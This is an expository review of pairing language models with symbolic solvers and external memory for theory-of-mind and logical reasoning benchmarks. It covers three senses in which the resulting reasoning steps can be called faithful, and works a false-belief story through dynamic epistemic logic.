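# Delegating belief and rule reasoning in language models to symbolic solvers and external memory, and whether the resulting steps are faithful

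## Belief problems, symbolic solvers and three meanings of "faithful"

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others. Psychologists have tested it since the early 1980s with false-belief tasks. Each task is a short story in which someone's belief has become untrue, followed by a question about that belief. In recent years researchers have given the same kind of story to large language models. The models do well on short stories and worse on long ones, where they lose track of who saw what. Similarly, as a chain of deductions grows, they apply the wrong rule or skip one.

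One remedy is to give part of the job to an ordinary program. The model rewrites the problem in a formal language, and the program then derives the answer or stores the facts. Such a system produces written steps that people would like to call "faithful", a word that has at least three meanings.

### One story and its questions

John and Mary are in a room and watch someone put chocolate in a drawer. John leaves. While he is out, Mary moves the chocolate to the table.

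John sees chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Mary, who knows he has left, then moves it to the table. "Where is the chocolate?" is a zero-order question because it concerns the world and nobody's belief about it, and the answer is the table. "Where does John think the chocolate is?" is first-order, and the answer is the drawer, where he last saw it. "Where does Mary think John thinks it is?" is second-order, and the answer is also the drawer, since Mary knows that John left before she moved the chocolate.

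The order of belief is the depth of nesting. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the list of characters in the question, starting with the outermost believer. The order is zero if the list is empty, one if it contains only John, and two if it contains Mary and then John. The MoToMQA test also counts the person answering as a level, so its numbers are higher.

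If we swap the names, the last question becomes "Where does John think Mary thinks the chocolate is?" The answer is still the drawer, but for a simpler reason, because as far as John knows, nothing has happened since they both saw the chocolate go in. Anyone who has worked out John's own belief already has the answer, without considering Mary. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into a measure called the effective order. They take the list of believers one name at a time (Mary, then Mary and John), find the latest event that settles each belief, and count the distinct events. "Mary thinks John thinks" has an effective order of two, because the move settles what Mary believes and the original placing settles what she takes John to believe. "John thinks Mary thinks" has an effective order of one, because the original placing settles both beliefs.

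### Handing part of the work to a program

The usual way to get more reasoning out of a language model is chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Users can elicit it by putting worked examples in the prompt or by adding "let's think step by step". Developers now also train "reasoning models" to write such text unprompted. For the chocolate story, it might be three sentences: John saw the drawer, John left, John missed the move. The reasoning is all in prose, and the model has to keep later sentences consistent with earlier ones by itself.

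More reasoning text does not reliably help. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, varied how much effort OpenAI's o3 model spent on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs. Accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model did markedly better without the answer options, and concluded that the models had been matching options instead of deducing. The length results may be confounded. The general settings capped output at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would cut off the output. If the cap applied to the reasoning text, some of those errors may just be truncated answers.

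A symbolic solver is a program that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules. Examples include theorem provers and model checkers, which test whether a statement holds in a formally described situation. A solver cannot process English, so the model first writes a formalisation, a formal statement of the natural-language problem. Other systems use the program mainly as an external working memory, a store outside the model for facts, rules or beliefs that the system reads and writes during reasoning. For the chocolate story, this could be a table with a row for each person. John's row would still contain "drawer" after Mary moves the chocolate, because he did not see her move it.

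HopTrace (You et al.) divides the work between a language model and a short program. A single call to the model turns the story into time-ordered records of what happened, who had access to it, and who knew of that access. The program then answers every question by searching the records from latest to earliest. For example, when asked where John thinks the chocolate is, it skips the record of the chocolate being moved, which John did not witness, stops at the record of it being put in the drawer, and returns "drawer".

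When You and colleagues had four models carry out the search themselves instead of leaving it to the program, average accuracy dropped by 20.4 percentage points. Most of the loss came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 29.2% and 34.4%, while GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the full method. Lei and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own system on older benchmarks and lost at most 1.5 points. For the strongest models, the program may therefore add little accuracy, and the case for using it rests more on what it guarantees.

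### The benchmarks

*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generates puzzles about what people can work out. In a typical puzzle, several people can see whether the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see their own, and they hear a series of public announcements. The model must then judge whether a statement is true, such as that one of them can now know whether everyone is muddy. The statements nest up to two levels deep. A model checker computed the correct labels, and two language-processing researchers who tried a sample scored 94% on average. The puzzles are about knowledge, which by definition cannot be false, so strictly speaking MindGames contains no false beliefs.

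Hi-ToM is closer to the chocolate story. Characters enter rooms, move objects between containers, leave, and sometimes deceive one another. The questions range from zero to fourth order, each with fifteen answer choices. You and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that its questions have much less depth than their labels suggest. Of the 120 fourth-order questions, only three depend on four distinct events, and for 85% the right answer is also the answer to a shallower question or the object's actual location. The answer key is also inconsistent. Each of the 600 questions appears in two prompt formats, and for 138 of them the official answers differ between the two.

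FANToM tests beliefs using conversations instead of moved objects. People join and leave a discussion, so each of them misses part of it. The model has to say what a person believes about a topic discussed in their absence, who could answer a given question, and who has a given piece of information. The strictest score, "All", counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers every type of question about it correctly.

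The MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM benchmarks also test inferences about goals. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes MMToM-QA as 600 questions about one person's long sequence of actions in a home, and MuMa-ToM as 900 examples in which several people act and talk. Both exist in video and text, though researchers often use the text alone. Inferring a goal means reasoning backwards from behaviour. For example, someone who opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there was probably not looking for chips.

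CLUTRR and ProofWriter test reasoning with rules and involve no beliefs. A CLUTRR item is a short story about a family, and the model has to infer how two people are related from the links between them, because the story doesn't state the relation directly. A ProofWriter item gives a list of facts and if-then rules in plain English, and the model has to decide whether a statement is true. In both, the designers can lengthen the chain of reasoning one step at a time, which makes it easy to see at what length a model starts to fail.

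Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that the belief benchmarks leave out the first of two steps in theory of mind. In a real exchange, a person has to decide whether to think about other people's beliefs, and how deeply, then work out what those beliefs are. A question beginning "Where does Mary think John thinks" already shows that beliefs matter and how deeply to reason about them. When Wagner and colleagues asked models to name the order of belief that each Hi-ToM and FANToM question required, GPT-4o was nearly perfect. They argue that the remaining step, working out the beliefs, is a logic problem.

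They mean this as a criticism, but it is also why delegation works here, since a solver can take over a logic problem. For the same reason, success on these tests shows little about conversations in which nobody has said whose beliefs matter. Sileo and Lernould raise a related worry about their own dataset, MindGames. A solver gets every puzzle right, but few people would credit it with theory of mind.

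### Older tests near their ceiling

The best-known false-belief task is the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and someone moves it to a basket. The test is close to useless for measuring current models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 on first- and second-order versions, and all got perfect scores, although there were only three stories for each order. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had models assign probabilities to the places where a character might look. GPT-5 put about 100% on the place that matched the character's false belief, while the older GPT-4o-mini put only 12 to 35% there.

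Two larger test sets from the same tradition, ToMi and BigToM, are in a similar position. Yi and colleagues left both out of their experiments because they considered them close to saturated. The BigToM scores they cite, 82% for GPT-4o and 86% for Gemini 2.0, look a little low for that, but results from newer models support their judgment. The four models that Lei and colleagues tested scored between 93% and 99% with plain chain of thought.

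Hi-ToM results are harder to interpret because they vary between studies. Lei et al. report 76 to 92% with chain of thought and 98.5 to 100% with their own method, RecToM. You et al. ran RecToM as a baseline, and it scored 67.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 98.5% for the same model in Lei et al. Plain chain of thought shows a similar gap, 70.6% against 92.3%. The two groups used different selections of questions and different prompts, and the disputed answer key may also explain some of the gap. A single Hi-ToM score is therefore weak evidence. FANToM leaves more room for improvement, with chain of thought scoring 69 to 88% in Lei et al.'s runs.

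Higher-order questions become hard again once the shortcuts are removed. You et al. wrote a benchmark, HopToM, with questions whose effective order equals their nesting depth. When answering directly, four leading models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. Extended thinking raised the fourth-order average to 60.5%. People also did badly, scoring 33.3% overall, though they could not reread the stories.

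Small changes to a familiar story can also still lead models to the wrong answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, while Tomer Ullman had made slight alterations that removed the false belief and so changed the right answer. De Haan and colleagues wrote seven new alterations of this kind. Current models got most of them right, but nearly every model failed the same two. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away, and Adu comes back. Claude's reasoning summary labelled this a classic false-belief task and gave the chest as the answer. But a flower on top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would presumably notice that it had gone. Similarly, John can see the chocolate on the table in the chocolate story if he walks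 back in before anyone asks the question.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

When a system answers a question about John's belief and shows its formalisation, a reader might call that formalisation faithful in any of three senses.

*Faithful translation* means that the formalisation matches the text. It fails if the model omits John's exit from the records, because the solver then places him in the room during the move and answers "table".

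*Faithful execution* means that the answer follows from the formalisation. It fails if the records correctly show that John was outside during the move but the system still answers "table".

*Causal faithfulness* means that the written steps produced the answer, so changing the steps changes the answer accordingly. It fails if someone edits the records so that John watches the move and the system still answers "drawer".

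A solver guarantees only the second of these. It receives only the formalisation, so it cannot check the records against the story. If the records omit John's exit, "table" is the valid conclusion from them, and the solver will derive it every time. Even the guarantee of execution assumes that the program has no bugs and that its designers chose sensible rules, such as the rule that a belief persists until something updates it.

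You et al. tested HopTrace on 90 of their questions, where it scored 73.1% with records written by the models and 100% with correct records and the same solver. Every error in that set therefore came from translation. Results also depended heavily on which model did the translating. On the full benchmark, HopTrace raised Gemma 4 31B from 33.2% to 67.7% but Qwen3-32B only from 25.3% to 38.7%, and Qwen's records often omitted who had seen whom.

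Translation errors can also go unnoticed. Yi and colleagues describe a case in which a man opens and closes one kitchen cabinet and starts on another. The model had recorded the first cabinet as a location instead of an object. Their program could not apply "open" to a location, so it stopped the trace there without raising an error. The model then answered a question about the man's goal from a record in which he had not looked inside anything.

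A right answer also doesn't show that the translation was right. If Mary's move is missing from the chocolate records, the solver still answers "drawer" to both belief questions, and only the zero-order question would reveal the error. Such lucky answers are probably common on Hi-ToM, because its fourth-order answers often match the lower-order ones.

Causal faithfulness depends on how the designers connect the solver to the final answer. If the system prints only the solver's output, editing the records changes the answer. Many systems connect the two less directly. In the one that Yi and colleagues built, the program computes only the sequence of world states, and the model reads that sequence and answers for itself. They inspected 40 of its wrong answers and found that in 27 the sequence was correct but the model had reasoned badly from it. The model can also ignore the sequence and answer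 "drawer" because it has seen many similar stories, so researchers test causal faithfulness by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes. Even when the system prints the solver's output directly, the model may have arrived at "drawer" first and written records to fit, and the solver would process those records like any others.

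## Translating rules into logic and running a solver

Much of the early work on pairing language models with solvers concerned rule problems, which are simpler than belief problems because nobody in them can be mistaken about a fact. Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and Faithful Chain-of-Thought, established the procedure that later systems still largely follow. Their scores are out of date because the systems ran on language models that are now obsolete.

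### The procedure

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps.

1. *Choose a formal language.* The designers pick one that suits the type of problem and has a solver. In Logic-LM they fix the choice in advance for each benchmark.
2. *Prompt for the formalisation.* The prompt explains the grammar of the language and gives a few worked examples, with each formula next to the English sentence it stands for.
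3. *Run the solver.* It returns an answer, or it stops with an error message because a formula breaks the grammar.
4. *Repair.* After an error, the model gets its faulty formulas, the error message and some common mistakes with their corrections, and tries again. The loop ends when the formulas run or the attempts run out.
5. *Read the result back.* A fixed rule can turn "entailed" into "true". When the solver returns a list of positions and the question is which vehicle is the oldest, a language model can write the answer instead.

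Repair is limited because error messages only concern grammar. A missing bracket triggers one, but a formula that confuses "above" with "below" still runs, and GPT-4 made that mistake in one published example. When Pan and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of repair on one benchmark, the share of formulas that ran kept rising while accuracy levelled off.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses voting instead of repair. It asks the model for ten translations, discards those that don't run, and takes the most common answer from the rest. Voting can also remove some errors of meaning, as long as the model doesn't make the same error most of the time.

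### A worked example

Pan and colleagues give a problem in which Karen does not download "Black Mirror", a Netflix show. If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it. She downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. The task is to determine whether "Black Mirror" is popular.

GPT-4 translated this into first-order logic, in which a single statement can cover every object. In the formulas, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if ... then" and ↔ means "if and only if".

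- NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)
- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
- ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))

The statement to test is Popular(blackMirror). A theorem prover can settle it by assuming that it is true and looking for a contradiction:

1. Assume Popular(blackMirror).
2. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show, so the rule about popular shows gives BingeWatch(karen, blackMirror).
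3. The rule about downloads then gives Download(karen, blackMirror).
4. This contradicts ¬Download(karen, blackMirror), so "Black Mirror" is not popular and the answer is "false".

If the prover can derive neither the statement nor its negation, the answer is "uncertain".

GPT-4's last formula doesn't quite match the English. It implies that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show, so if she downloaded a podcast, the solver could prove that the podcast is a Netflix show. The answer is still right because the proof only uses the step from binge-watching to downloading.

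Omissions usually do more damage. If the model had left out that "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show, the derivation would stop at its second step and the solver would return "uncertain". In a real case from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book "Walden". The model wrote Reads(Harry, Walden) but left out that Harry is a person and that "Walden" is a book, so the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses the same case to argue that translation tends to lose what human readers take for granted.

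### Choosing the formal language

A *logic program* consists of facts and if-then rules. The solver applies the rules to the facts until it reaches the query, or works backwards from the query to the facts. Logic programs are easy to write and suit benchmarks such as ProofWriter, where the task is to follow a chain of rules. They fail on the Karen problem as written, because none of its rules has "is popular" as its conclusion. Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, normally treats whatever it can't prove as false, so it would give the right answer, but only because it couldn't prove that Karen is popular.

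A *first-order prover* such as Prover9 can prove statements by contradiction and handle "or", "not" and "there is". But its search may run until it hits a time limit, because no program can decide in every case whether one first-order statement follows from others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists exponential growth of the search and brittle translation among the main weaknesses of solver-based methods. A richer grammar also gives the language model more ways to write something that doesn't run.

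*Constraint solvers* suit puzzles with a fixed set of possibilities. In a problem about five books on a shelf, each book gets a number from 1 to 5, and "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book. The solver then looks for arrangements that satisfy every condition. Pan and colleagues argue that chain of thought is poor at eliminating possibilities this way because it tends to move forward from known facts. They use Z3, a more general solver from Microsoft, for law-school admission questions because a condition such as "exactly three other technicians" requires counting.

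*Executable code*, usually Python, is the obvious choice for arithmetic. Models have also seen a great deal of it in training, which matters because they can make syntax errors in less familiar languages. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's Codex model write some of its answers in Datalog, a much rarer logic-programming language. Among the questions on one benchmark that their system got wrong and chain of thought got right, 29% of the errors were syntax errors. The drawback of Python is that the model has to work out how to solve the problem before it can write the program's steps, whereas a set of formulas or constraints only describes the problem. Code therefore leaves more of the reasoning with the model.

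### Results from 2023

Lyu and colleagues used three formal languages and tested ten datasets, five of them arithmetic word problems. For CLUTRR, a benchmark of family relationships, the model turns each link in the story into a formula. If Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter and Vincent is Dorothy's son, a small program looks up "son of a daughter" in a table of family rules and returns "grandson".

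The table compares the three systems with chain of thought from the same language model. PrOntoQA contains generated five-step deductions, while FOLIO contains more natural problems written by experts. LogicalDeduction has puzzles about the order of objects, AR-LSAT the law-school questions, GSM8K school arithmetic, and StrategyQA yes/no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge.

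| System and model | Benchmark | Chain of thought (%) | With solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LogicalDeduction | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | about 72 | 98.3 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |
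| Faithful Chain-of-Thought, Codex | GSM8K | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought, Codex | CLUTRR | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought, Codex | StrategyQA | 72.5 | 63.0 |

Pan and colleagues claim an improvement on every dataset, but with GPT-4, using the solver scored more than 15 points below chain of thought on PrOntoQA. All the formulas for that benchmark ran, so the errors presumably came from translations that were syntactically valid but misstated the problem. The reported 18.4% gain over chain of thought is a relative improvement with the older GPT-3.5, equal to about nine percentage points.

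Solvers helped most on long deductions. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought was 7.1% on problems that needed no inference and 39.4% on the deepest ones. With LINC, GPT-4's accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every depth. This makes sense because a longer deduction makes more work for the solver but not necessarily for the translator. With GPT-4, the two systems differ by almost 19 points on ProofWriter, but they used different solvers and different samples of problems, and only LINC took a majority vote over several translations.

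On FOLIO, LINC and chain of thought scored about the same but made different mistakes. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought. But it answered "uncertain" much more often, and correctly identified only 60% of the true and false cases, against 75% for chain of thought. This is because, as in the Harry problem, a missing fact breaks a proof, and translations rarely contain an invented fact that would complete a false one. Of the 74 problems that at least one method got wrong, both got only 21 wrong, and most of those were ambiguous or faulty. A user who cares more about false claims than missed ones would therefore have a reason to prefer the solver even at equal accuracy.

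Both groups also tested their methods without the solver. When Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the program and then predict the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K and 19.4 on CLUTRR, but rose slightly on a robot-planning task in which the answer was almost a copy of the written steps. Olausson and colleagues had their models write the formulas and then answer directly, which did not appear to improve on using no formulas. For the models of 2023, then, the benefit came from running the formalisation, and writing it was not enough.

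### SymbCoT and symbolic steps without a solver

Xu, Fei and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, used logical formulas without an external solver. In their system, SymbCoT, a single language model uses a different prompt for each of four steps: translating the problem into formulas, planning the derivation, carrying it out by citing rules of logic, and verifying the result.

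*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) groups SymbCoT with two similar systems, FLARE and CoMAT, as responses to the problem that a syntax error can stop an external solver from running. A language model can still interpret a formula with a missing bracket. If the original English is still in its prompt, it can also fill in missing facts, such as that Harry is a person.

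But a program no longer guarantees that the steps are valid. In the Karen problem, SymbCoT could write all three formulas correctly, derive that Karen downloads "Black Mirror", overlook the contradiction and answer "true". The verification prompt might catch this, but the same model does the verifying and may well repeat the mistake. The paper's title calls the reasoning "faithful", but SymbCoT's "solver" is chain of thought in logical notation, so its faithfulness depends on how the model behaves.

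Xu and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy on FOLIO with GPT-4, against 78.9% for Logic-LM. FOLIO's usual test set has 204 problems, so the difference is about nine problems. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems they examined, so a gap of nine is hard to interpret.

Writing formulas without running them helped in SymbCoT but not in LINC's experiments, probably because SymbCoT also writes out the derivation, while Olausson and colleagues asked for the answer straight after the formulas. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, simplify the idea to a single call, with worked examples in the prompt that mark each inference step with light symbolic notation. They report clear gains over ordinary chain of thought on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, but not on FOLIO, where the language is most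 natural.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Lyu and colleagues cared about explanation as much as accuracy. They show a chain of thought that ends in the answer "0" although the reasoning never mentions that number, so a reader can't tell where the answer came from. In an early version of their abstract, they called their system a "faithful-by-construction framework".

The claim holds for the link from the program to the answer, because the answer is whatever the program outputs. This guarantees faithful execution and part of causal faithfulness. In their version of the claim, Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", which means the translation must be faithful.

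The link from the question to the program has no such guarantee, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage is still opaque. Their human evaluation gives some idea of how often a right answer comes from a bad program. Crowd workers who reviewed the reasoning behind correct answers judged more than 90% of it fully correct on arithmetic, but only 66.7% on StrategyQA, where a yes/no answer is easy to get right by luck. (Some of the workers' objections were themselves mistaken.) In one case the model wrote that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India, then correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests.

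StrategyQA also shows that a solver may do little of the reasoning. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model first recalls the densities of a pear and of water. The Datalog program then compares them, so the guarantee covers only the comparison.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the plain-English comments that Lyu and colleagues place between the lines of code. In the main experiments, nothing forces a comment to agree with the code below it, and removing all the comments hardly changed accuracy on three of the four datasets they tested. A reader who can't follow Python and relies on the comments is reading an explanation that the solver never used.

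Additions to the basic design weaken the claim further. Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought when a formalisation won't run. On AR-LSAT, only about a third of GPT-4's formalisations ran, so most of the system's answers there came from ordinary prose reasoning. LINC takes a vote over ten translations, so correcting or corrupting one of them would often leave the final answer unchanged. A language model that translates the solver's result back into English can also misreport it.

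The approach applies only to problems that can be written in symbols. In *Lie to Me*, a study of whether reasoning models mention what influenced their answers, Young (2026) notes that Faithful Chain-of-Thought provides verifiable faithfulness but doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. Moral advice, for example, has no obvious translation into Datalog.

### Solvers with newer models

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke ask whether solvers still help on the standard benchmarks, given how much chain of thought has improved since 2023. For models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, a solver adds less than 2% on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and LogicalDeduction, probably because those benchmarks leave little room for improvement. On synthetic problems of controlled difficulty, solver-based methods hold up better than chain of thought. With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters also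 match the large proprietary ones. Models below that size mainly struggle to write formulas that run, while larger models mainly struggle to write formulas with the right meaning.

This fits what You and colleagues found for the strongest models on belief questions. Using a solver now seems to improve accuracy mostly for smaller models and for problems harder than the usual benchmarks.

Solver-based methods may do worse than chain of thought when the translator is weak. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), chain of thought was more accurate than the solver-based methods, including LINC. With the small Qwen2.5 7B model, one of the two most common faults was using the same predicate with different numbers of arguments, which was also the fault Olausson and colleagues saw most often in 2023. Chain of thought often gave "true" or "false" when the right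 answer was "uncertain". On FOLIO, LINC had made the opposite error, giving "uncertain" when the right answer was "true" or "false".

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, try to improve the translator by training it. They taught four models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters to write their reasoning as a graph. In an arithmetic problem, each node is a number or an operation on other nodes. A program computes the nodes in order and takes the last one as the answer. The models first learned from example graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for valid graphs, right answers and intermediate values that matched a reference graph.

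On iGSM, a set of generated arithmetic problems, the graph-trained models averaged 59%, against 49% for the same models trained on ordinary chains of thought. On ProofWriter, where the whole proof had to match the reference, they averaged 61% against 48%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 19%, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in free text reached 61%. Senatorov and colleagues suspect that the free-text models had memorised solutions, since MATH showed the most signs of having been in the training data. Many competition problems probably also don't reduce to a short graph of arithmetic operations.

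The most revealing test uses GSM8k+, a version of GSM8K that redefines the arithmetic symbols. For example, a prompt might define a + b as a plus b minus 2. The models wrote a graph and then gave their own answer. For Qwen3-4B, running the graph gave the right answer 44.3% of the time, but the model's own answer was right only 0.2% of the time. In 42.0% of cases, its answer matched the solution to the original GSM8K problem, so the model had often written a correct graph and then given an answer memorized from training.

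A system that printed the graph's result would have hidden this and been right much more often. Senatorov and colleagues also edited the graphs and had the models answer again. The stated answer agreed with the graph both before and after the edit in 48% of cases on iGSM, 52% on ProofWriter and 0% on GSM8k+.

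## Writing a belief story in dynamic epistemic logic

The solvers in the previous section work from one list of facts that holds for everyone. The chocolate story needs more than one list, because John's beliefs about the room are out of date, while Mary has correct beliefs about the room and also beliefs about what John believes. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) is a logic of what agents know or believe and how events change it. It treats the story as a series of belief states, and each event, together with who noticed it, turns one state into the next.

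Jaakko Hintikka worked out the logic of static knowledge and belief in 1962, and Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki added a general way to describe events in 1998. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing*, first presented in 2014 and later extended, applies the combined logic to false-belief tasks.

### The language

Let p stand for "the chocolate is in the drawer". The grammar for building formulas is:

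φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | B_i φ

A formula is a basic fact such as p, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or B_i φ, which means "agent i believes φ". B_i can precede any formula, including one that begins with a B, so beliefs can nest to any depth. If p means that the chocolate is in the drawer, then B_John p means that John believes it is there, and B_Mary B_John p means that Mary believes that John believes it is there. John has a false belief when ¬p ∧ B_John p is true. Bolander also includes an operator for common belief, where everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

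### States

An epistemic model is a triple M = (W, R, V).

- W is a set of *worlds*. Each world is one complete way things could be.
- R gives every agent i an *accessibility relation* R_i. If w R_i v, then in world w agent i considers v possible. It helps to picture this as an arrow from w to v with the agent's name on it.
- V is the *valuation*, which lists the worlds where each basic fact is true.

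A state is an epistemic model with one world marked as the actual one. The rule for belief, with ⊨ meaning that a formula is true at a world, is:

M, w ⊨ B_i φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every v such that w R_i v

John believes p if p is true in every world his arrows lead to from the actual world. If p is true in one of these worlds and false in another, he has no belief either way. To check B_Mary B_John p (Mary believes that John believes p), we follow Mary's arrows from the actual world, then John's arrows from each world we reach, and check that p is true in all the worlds his arrows lead to.

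Under this rule, everyone is a perfect reasoner. Any logical consequence of John's beliefs is true in every world he considers possible, so he believes it too. Sileo and Lernould allow for this in MindGames by writing that a person "can know" something, since a real person might fail to work it out.

### Events and the product update

An event model is a tuple (E, Q, pre, post).

- E is a set of events, one of which actually happens.
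- Q gives every agent a relation between events. If e Q_i f, then when e happens, agent i considers it possible that f is what is happening.
- pre(e) is the *precondition*, a formula that must be true for e to happen.
- post(e) is the *postcondition*, the facts that e makes true or false.

The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives events only preconditions, so they can inform people but can't change facts about the world. For example, it can represent Mary announcing where the chocolate is, but not moving it.

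The product update combines a state with an event model. Its three clauses give the new worlds, the new arrows and the new facts:

- W′ = {(w, e) : M, w ⊨ pre(e)}
- (w, e) R′_i (v, f) if and only if w R_i v and e Q_i f
- p is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e) makes p true, or p was true at w and post(e) doesn't make it false

We pair every old world with every event that could have happened in it. An agent considers a pair possible if they considered both its world and its event possible. Facts stay the same unless the event changes them.

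### The chocolate story step by step

The story of John and Mary comes from *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which uses DEL to label training data for a verifier. We start just after John has left, with a single world, w, where p is true. John and Mary each have an arrow from w to itself, so both believe that the chocolate is in the drawer, and each believes that the other believes this.

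The event model has two events. "Move" makes p false, "nothing" changes no facts, and neither has a precondition. Mary knows she is making the move, so her arrow from "move" leads back to "move". John is out of the room and believes nothing is happening, so his arrow from "move" leads to "nothing". From "nothing", both have an arrow back to "nothing".

1. *Worlds.* Either event could have happened in w, so there are two new worlds, (w, move) and (w, nothing). The actual one is (w, move).
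2. *Facts.* The move makes p false at (w, move). At (w, nothing), p is still true.
3. *Arrows.* John had an arrow from w to w and has one from "move" to "nothing", so he gets an arrow from (w, move) to (w, nothing). The same clause gives all the others.

| World | Is p true? | Mary's arrow leads to | John's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, move), actual | No | (w, move) | (w, nothing) |
| (w, nothing) | Yes | (w, nothing) | (w, nothing) |

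We can now read off the answers, starting each time from (w, move).

- *¬p is true*, because p is false at the actual world.
- *B_John p is true*, because John's only arrow leads to (w, nothing), where p is true.
- *B_Mary B_John p is true*. Mary's only arrow leads back to (w, move), and from there John's leads to (w, nothing), where p is true.
- *B_John B_Mary p is true*. John's arrow leads to (w, nothing), and Mary's arrow stays there.

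The two second-order questions have the same answer, but evaluating them involves different worlds. Evaluating "Mary thinks John thinks" passes through the actual world before reaching the outdated one, while evaluating "John thinks Mary thinks" goes straight to the outdated world and stays there. This difference is why You and colleagues give the first question an effective order of two and the second an effective order of one. Questions of any higher order require more steps along the same arrows but no additional worlds.

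### Who saw the move

The event model gives the right answers here, but it would give a wrong one if John had never left. The starting state would still be the single world w, and after applying the same event model, John would believe that the chocolate is in the drawer even though he watched Mary take it out. The arrow from "move" to "nothing" assumes that John is absent, although the sentence "Mary moves the chocolate" contains no information about him. Bolander found this problem in his own first formalisation of the Sally–Anne test.

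His solution is to attach conditions to the arrows between events. He adds basic facts of the form "i sees j", meaning that i observes whatever j does. John's arrow from "move" now leads back to "move" if he sees Mary and to "nothing" if he doesn't. In the product update, Q_i(e, f) becomes a formula, and the clause for arrows becomes:

(w, e) R′_i (v, f) if and only if w R_i v and M, w ⊨ Q_i(e, f)

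With these *edge-conditioned* events, two templates cover the whole story, and a program can fill in all the arrows. In do(i, φ), agent i makes φ true, and everyone who sees i notices. The event oc(φ) changes who sees whom, and only the people whose view changes notice it. John's exit is oc(¬(John sees Mary) ∧ ¬(Mary sees John)), and the move is do(Mary, ¬p).

Bolander's own version of the chocolate task has a twist. After leaving, John peeks through the window without Mary noticing, which is oc(John sees Mary). Mary then moves the chocolate. The result has three worlds that matter:

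- In the *actual world*, the chocolate has moved and John saw it. John's arrow leads back here, and Mary's leads to the next world.
- In *Mary's world*, the chocolate has moved and John missed it. Mary's arrow leads back here, and John's leads to the last world.
- In the *outdated world*, the chocolate is still in the drawer. Both arrows stay here.

John therefore correctly believes that the chocolate has moved. Mary believes he still thinks it is in the drawer, and John believes that she believes this.

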